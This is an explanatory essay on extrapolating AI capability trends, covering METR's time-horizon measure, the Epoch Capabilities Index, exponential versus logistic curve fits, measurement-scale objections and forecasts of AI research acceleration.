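# Extrapolating AI capability trends, and what progress in one capability implies about others

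## Capability trends and the two questions forecasters ask of them

Extrapolating capability trends is one of the main ways of forecasting artificial intelligence. The forecaster picks a measure of what AI systems can do, records its value for the leading systems of each year, fits a curve and uses it to predict later values. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. In March 2025 it published a chart showing that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and other forecasters have built their own models on it.

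Some people disagree about whether the trend in the chart will continue. Others accept that AI will keep improving but disagree about whether steady improvement is a reason to expect much faster improvement, and whether gains in programming predict gains in other areas. Both of these arguments depend on a few definitions.

### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose the longest task an AI system can handle takes one hour today, and that this length doubles every six months. It reaches two hours after six months, four after a year and sixteen after two years. If it instead grew by a constant amount, one hour every six months, it would reach only five hours after two years.

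The doubling time is how long each doubling takes, here six months. Going from a value a to a value b takes log₂(b/a) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the forecast. Going from one hour to 64 hours takes six doublings, which is three years at six months each, or two years at four months each.

A chart with an ordinary vertical axis shows exponential growth badly. If the axis runs to four hours and the chart is 24 centimetres tall, a one-minute task sits a millimetre above the bottom and anything much shorter disappears. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reminds readers of METR's chart how much such a line can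 hide. One version of the chart runs from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

Exponential growth rarely continues forever. A logistic curve, or sigmoid, grows almost exponentially at first, slows after its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. For example, if 1% of households own a product and the odds of ownership (owners divided by non-owners) double each year, ownership follows a logistic curve. The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same start.

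| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% |

By year seven the exponential has passed 100%, which is impossible. In year three, though, the two curves differ by half a percentage point, and a forecaster with slightly noisy survey data could not tell them apart. The ceiling in this example is known to be 100%, but for many measures of AI nobody knows where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

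Growth can also be faster than exponential, meaning the doubling time shrinks. For example, one doubling might take eight months, the next six, and the one after that four. On a logarithmic scale, such a curve bends upward. People who expect AI to speed up AI research often have this shape in mind.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that a computer can score. One of the easiest is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with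 the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR then timed contractors, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they did the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (an average suited to quantities that differ by ratios). The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

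Next came the AI agents, an agent being a model together with software that lets it use tools. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure against a threshold meant to represent human performance. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to that fall:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task in human time and p is the agent's chance of success. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls around that point.

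Suppose the fit gives an agent an h of 100 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 50% on a 100-minute task, 80% on a 20-minute task and 20% on a 500-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 20 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That is a typical gap: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (The curve in this step is logistic, but it describes how one agent copes with longer and longer tasks at a single date. It does not imply that progress over the years will level off.)

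The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings later. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Difficulty is measured by how long a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the code. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes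 and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The other measure forecasters use most is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, so a model gains more from doing well on harder tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that equal steps on this or any other scale of AI capability represent equal improvements.

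### Correlation and conditional probability

A commuter keeps a diary for 100 working days. It rains on 30 of them. The bus is late on 20, and 12 of those 20 are rainy.

The probability of a late bus is 20%. The conditional probability of a late bus given rain, written P(late | rain), is 40%, because the bus was late on 12 of the 30 rainy days. The order matters, since P(rain | late) is 60%, because it rained on 12 of the 20 days when the bus was late.

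Correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises, in a straight line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together in a straight line). If the commuter scores rain and lateness as 1 or 0 each day, the correlation is about 0.33. Rain helps predict whether the bus will be late, but many late buses come on dry days.

A correlation between two measures doesn't show why they move together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. AI capabilities pose the same problem, since almost any two that have improved since 2019 will correlate over that period. Forecasters still use such correlations. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a forecaster can infer from a 15-point gain that the horizon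 has doubled three times, making it eight times as long, without running METR's tasks.

### When a trend may be extended, and what follows if it is

The first question is when a fitted trend may be extended into the future. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or about six and a half doublings. If each doubling takes 207 days, models would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2028. (Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, because o3 was above their fitted line.) If each doubling takes four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, models would reach it in mid-2027. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant for another six or seven doublings. Kwa and colleagues note that training models specifically to act as agents or automating AI research could shorten the doubling time, while limits on the growth of computing power could lengthen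 it.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making forecasts for that year, the researcher already considered the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. Naam thinks the trend lines greatly overstate how well AI does real work. He calculates that AI systems inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, 1/33 of the length that extrapolating from ECI scores suggests.

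The second question is whether someone who accepts moderate progress should therefore expect faster progress, or whether someone who accepts progress in one capability should therefore expect it in others. This is a question about conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to moderate progress by some date and 15% to very fast progress, and that very fast progress always passes through moderate progress. Then P(fast | moderate) is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. If this forecaster learns that moderate progress is certain, their probability of very fast progress should rise from 15% to 25%, which is still far from expecting it. A larger increase needs some further reason, for instance that moderate progress *causes* fast progress.

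Many forecasters now think they have such a reason. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. All of these forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the report, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put even odds on that happening before 2029.

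Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites a rival explanation for the acceleration from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it.

Inferring one capability from another raises separate doubts. Kwa and colleagues suggested that an AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks might be "significantly generally capable", because performance in different areas of AI had been correlated in the past. But capabilities with similar trends can be at very different levels. METR's (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's agents a success rate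 of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, models in that update designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

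The two camps often look at different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania counts himself among those who regard AI as a normal technology. He says this group prefers market indicators, while people who expect a transformation listen to those who work in the industry. The people most alarmed about AI have become much more so. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prospect of an overthrow that soon an outlier and reports that most people who fear such risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

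Planning depends on which of these people is right. Many AI developers have committed to safeguards that depend on what their models can do. If a horizon arrives 18 months early, which is the gap between the two dates worked out above, the safeguards may not be ready. A developer who expects one capability to bring others with it will also prepare different safeguards. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift dates dramatically, and he wants plans that would work whether the decisive events came in 2027 or later.

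## Choosing a measure of capability

Whether AI is improving exponentially depends on the scale. If the best model's ECI rises by 15 points every year, progress is linear in ECI. But by the rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points, the horizon grows exponentially, becoming eight times as long each year.

| Year | ECI | Gain in ECI | 80% horizon | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
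| 0 | 150 | | 30 minutes | |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 32 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 256 hours | 224 hours |

Both halves of the table cover the same models. Their ECI grows by the same amount every year, while their horizon grows exponentially.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Suppose it is the end of year one and forecasters want to predict when the horizon will reach 32 hours. A forecaster who extends the ECI trend expects 180 points, and so a 32-hour horizon, in year two. Extending the eightfold growth of the horizon gives the same answer. But a forecaster who expects the horizon to keep growing by 3.5 hours a year, as it did in the first year, would say year nine. Extending a straight line assumes that progress will stay steady on the chosen scale.

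### How the ECI combines benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole history of language models. Early models score close to zero on the hard ones and recent models score close to 100% on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each score follows this equation:

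score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the S-shaped function from the time horizon formula, so a model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α varies by benchmark and determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

Two benchmarks can be compared when some models have taken both. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If the same model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. If a second model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, its capability must be 3, and it should score about 95% on the easier benchmark. With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

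The zero and the unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave an easy benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 instead of the 150 it has on Epoch AI's scale. Percentage changes in the ECI are therefore meaningless. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10% on Epoch AI's scale but about 24% on Ho and colleagues' scale.

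The method also assumes that capability is a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but think it works well enough to be useful. For example, some Claude models do better than the equation predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Another weakness is that the method uses each benchmark's average score and ignores results on individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make that benchmark count about twice as much.

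### Checking the conversion to time horizons

The rule of five points per doubling comes from Epoch AI, which says only that the rule "appeared to roughly correspond" to METR's time horizon when the index was new. Epoch AI doesn't mention the 80% horizon, and the original comparison was with the 50% horizon, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant.

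The rule seems to work for both the 50% and 80% horizons. The consultant fitted the logarithm of each to Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some internal benchmarks. The fits predict 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours. Both predicted horizons are about 2.1 times as long for Mythos Preview, so a one-point increase in the index multiplies the horizon by about the same factor at either success rate.

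Five ECI points per doubling is also roughly right. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon was proportional to exp(3.69 × C), where C is capability on their scale, and that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The horizon therefore doubles with every 0.19 units of C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on Epoch AI's, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points.

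The difference between 4.5 and 5 points per doubling matters more the further ahead one looks. At 15 points a year, three years adds 45 points. That is nine doublings at five points each, which makes the horizon 512 times as long, or ten doublings at 4.5 points each, which makes it 1,024 times as long. Epoch AI measures a slower pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, which at five points per doubling lowers the horizon's growth from eight times a year to about seven.

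### Ordinal and interval scales

The order in which runners finish a race is an ordinal scale. It shows who beat whom, but not by how much. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because every degree is the same size. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. Doubling only makes sense on a scale with equal units and a true zero, such as length or time.

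A forecaster needs an interval scale to say that AI capability is growing steadily, and also a true zero to say that it is growing exponentially. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has either. A model that scores higher than another on a maths test is probably better at maths, even if the test is a rough guide. But to know how *much* better, we would need scores that track mathematical ability almost exactly. Going from 50% to 60% could take a small improvement in ability, and going from 60% to 70% a huge one.

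Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive whether a model starts at 100 or at 140. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve the statisticians chose. On that curve, raising a score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, the first increase would take about one and a half times as much gain in capability as the second.

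We can't tell from the benchmark data which is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more about the choice of benchmarks. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and many benchmarks since 2024 have tested the kinds of reasoning that newer models are especially good at. He estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This could make progress appear to speed up in 2024 even if capability grew steadily.

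METR's time horizons show a similar change of pace in 2024, but the two measures may share a distortion, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the change is real. METR's suite also combines different sets of very short and longer tasks, and Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate models more sharply too, though he calls his explanation far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues found that removing benchmarks at random barely changed the average pace of progress, but this wouldn't expose a bias that most of the newer benchmarks share.

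Some conclusions only require a measure to rank models in the right order. If one developer's models reach a certain level in January and a rival's reach it in September, the rival is eight months behind on every scale that keeps the same order. If the rival then takes six months to reach a higher level, and the first developer took a year to get from the same starting level to that one, the rival was faster. But order alone can't show whether progress from level one to level two was faster than progress from level two to level three, because that depends on how far apart the levels are. Claims that AI is accelerating usually depend on that comparison.

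### Measuring capability in human hours

Hours have equal units and a true zero, so a time horizon that grows from one hour to two has doubled, and it is meaningful to say that time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis's objection doesn't apply to that claim, but it does apply to treating the time horizon as a measure of capability itself. Lewis gives the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the update from one to the other would be a bigger advance than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5.

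Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because of how the time people need for a task depends on its difficulty. Studies of human test-takers often model this time as growing exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to the person's ability. If that is right, a model that improves in equal steps will be able to do tasks that take people twice as long, then four times as long, then eight. The logarithm of the time horizon would then be a better measure of capability than the horizon itself, and progress would be closer to linear.

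Even on a logarithmic scale, however, equal distances may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, f:

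log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, a is the AI's ability, and b is a positive number shared by all the AIs. The curve f can bend but never slope downward. If f turned out to be a straight line, METR's assumption would be correct.

The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding doesn't depend on having an interval scale of capability, because two tasks that are equally hard for AI are equally hard on any scale that preserves the order of difficulty.

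Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by fitting it to some families of related tasks and predicting the results on the others. Both versions of their model were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the finding changes estimates of past progress more than estimates of recent progress.

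Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But when they rescaled their estimates of each AI's ability, a, to fit METR's chart, the estimates matched it almost perfectly, and more closely than their own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability, expressed in minutes. The rescaling works because f is nearly straight outside the flat region. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether f would be flat, steep or straight beyond that.

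Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success on video-understanding tasks. METR also notes that pay didn't correlate with the models' success rate on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid programming jobs, which is puzzling because better-paid jobs should take engineers longer.

### Objections to METR's tasks

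The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. A computer scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with others. METR rates its tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors that make real work harder. In its original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is out of date, because time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published it. But the tasks in the current suite are still tidy, with an average messiness of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

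Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its main collection of software tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. If models memorised some solutions, their scores would be too high on those tasks but not on others.

He has further doubts about the human times. METR had 286 successful attempts for 97 of the tasks, about three per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly.

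METR published its own list of limitations in the same month, January 2026. It agrees that the best engineers would be faster than the people it timed, but adds that leaving out failed attempts creates the opposite bias, making tasks seem shorter than they are. It argues that consistency matters more than the exact times. If every task took people half as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same.

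Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious. METR thinks even these would have little effect on the long-run trend, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, that adds one false doubling to the 13. But in a year with three real doublings, the same error would make progress look a third faster than it was.

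This is a realistic worry, because METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that it thinks take eight hours or more. METR concedes that it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Its estimates for single models are also very imprecise. For example, it gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of three and a half doublings.

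### Choosing a success rate

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success rate. He wrote in May 2026, after METR's chart reached 16 hours with Mythos Preview and some commentators said the model had "broken" it. Marcus replies that the model had run out of hard tasks only by the standard of 50% success. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and argues that a chart that counts a model as capable when it fails half the time gives little information about reliability. He also points out that the chart covers only software, and compares people who extend it indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double in weight in its first four months and expects it to keep doubling until college.

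METR agrees that a 50% horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over all tasks of that length to an AI. Some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

A stricter success threshold gives a much shorter horizon. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. On the same curve, its 95% horizon is about three minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. If later models have curves of the same shape, all these horizons double at the same rate. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, so with a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon reaches it more than two and a half years after. Both Witkin and Marcus accept that the 80% chart has much the same shape as the 50% one.

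Nobody has good enough data to check the 99% figure. METR estimates that checking it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon is a practical compromise for now because it is still short enough for METR's suite to measure in the strongest models, whose 50% horizons are near or beyond the length of the suite's longest tasks. But METR derives both horizons from a single two-parameter curve fitted to all of a model's results, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement of reliability. A model that gets better at long, difficult tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones.

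## Fitting a curve to the data

A forecaster using the 50% time horizon has a list of models, each with a horizon and a release date, and fits a curve to estimate the rate of growth. In January, METR (2026) published new horizons for 14 models, measured on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. In its comparison of the new suite with the old one, six models had a longer horizon than any earlier model listed.

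| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.32 |

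Each doubling adds one to the last column, so the regression fits a straight line to it:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here h is the horizon and d is the number of days since GPT-4's release. Least-squares regression picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. For these six models, b is 0.0073 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b, or 137 days. With natural logarithms, the slope is 0.00506 and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, again 137 days. Omitting the ln 2, an easy mistake, would give 198 days.

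Some people skip the regression and compare two models. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 there are 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or 151 days per doubling. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 there are 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or 113 days per doubling. The results differ partly because GPT-4 was above the fitted line, which puts GPT-4 at only 2.1 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below it. A regression depends less on any single model, but it still depends on which models the forecaster includes.

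### The choice of window

METR's own estimates draw on more models, and they vary even more with the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | 167-hour horizon at the January pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

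The last column starts from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and adds the five doublings needed to reach a working month. The choice of window moves the resulting date by 17 months.

A long window contains more doublings, so a mistake about one model matters less. It also leaves the forecaster less room to pick a start date that gives the answer they want. But old models are a poor guide if the pace has changed. METR's original report suggested that progress may have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, though *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. That post, written after the January estimates, puts growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling about every 3.6 months. It expects a slower pace once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing.

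Part of the fast pace since 2024 may come from a range of METR's scale that is easy for models to cross. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and a trend measured from 2024 starts inside that range. METR estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. About two and a half of the six doublings from there to Opus 4.5 lie below 30 minutes. The 113-day doubling time avoids this problem because it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past 30 minutes, but it depends on only two models. It would be 182 days if Opus 4.5 were at the bottom of its confidence interval and 76 days if it were at the top.

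Changing the tasks also changed the slope. The new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The slope since 2019 hardly changed, but METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it hadn't re-run on the new suite.

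In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's didn't change, the doubling time would rise from 113 days to 130. METR warns that its results are growing more sensitive to choices like this as models solve more of the tasks in its suite.

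Later models offer a check on the windows. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 7 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days and 9 hours if it doubles every 89 days. But METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy," and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the result is compatible with either pace.

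Forecasts from the different windows diverge over time, so later results distinguish them better. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days) and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Extrapolated to Astra's release, nine months after that of Opus 4.5, the trend since 2019 gives a horizon of 14 hours, the trend since 2023 gives 24, and the trend since 2024 gives 49. A 40-hour week is closest to the last of these. The figure is rounded and second-hand, and the tasks had changed, but it suggests that anyone who relied on the full window in January forecast too little progress.

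### How a logistic curve hides

A straight line through the logarithms assumes that growth is exponential but, as the example of household ownership showed, a logistic curve starts almost the same way. How far apart the two are depends on how close the logistic curve is to its ceiling. Call the ceiling L and the value of the exponential E. Then:

logistic value = E / (1 + E/L)

At the inflection point, the exponential E equals the logistic curve's ceiling L, and the logistic curve is at half of E. One doubling earlier, E is half of L, and the logistic curve is at two-thirds of E.

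| Doublings before the inflection | E as a share of the ceiling | Logistic curve's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 11% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

The lower end of METR's confidence interval is 47% below the central estimate for Opus 4.5 and 45% below it for GPT-5. Even at the inflection, the shortfall from the exponential trend is only about as large as the plausible error in a single model's estimate. Three doublings earlier, or one year at four months per doubling, the gap would be 11%, which is too small to detect.

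This is even harder in practice because nobody knows the true exponential in advance. The forecaster has to fit one to the same points, which tilts the line towards them and closes part of the gap. Several disappointing models in a row would be better evidence than one, but the models all attempt the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent. Repeating the tasks also adds little evidence. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if the attempts were independent.

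Early data also leave the ceiling almost unknown. When the exponential reaches five hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is at 4.8 hours, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is at 5.0. No current measurement could tell those two curves apart, even though they later diverge widely.

### The June 2025 inflection

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and put its inflection in the past, on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but had put the inflection far in the future.

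The difference comes largely from how each group measured error. Ge and colleagues averaged the squared gap between each model's actual and predicted horizon, using minutes rather than logarithms. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Early models barely affect this measure. Suppose a curve predicts one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, and 100 minutes for a recent model whose horizon was 120 minutes. The GPT-2 prediction is 30 times too high but adds only about 1 to the sum of squares, while the prediction for the recent model is off by a sixth and adds 400. On a logarithmic scale, nearly all the error would come from GPT-2. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid therefore had to match only the last few models to score well, and its score is little evidence of how well it fits the earlier years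 of growth. They also test METR's line on a measure that METR didn't fit it to minimise, and acknowledge that this is unfair.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original suite, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A logistic curve that passes near both and has its inflection in early June must therefore level off at roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in Ge and colleagues' data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. That was weak evidence against the curve, because the confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes.

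Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% on the new suite. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at just over five hours, which is the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and just over an eighth of a working week.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components, which has held up better as an idea:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without training in step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. The reasoning component is zero for models that lack the training. Each component follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes.

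When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If each of two components doubles every year, their product quadruples. If one of them stops growing, the product only doubles each year, unless a new component starts doubling just as the old one stops. A series of S-curves can therefore look like a single exponential as long as new ones arrive in time. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially before the first inflection, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last.

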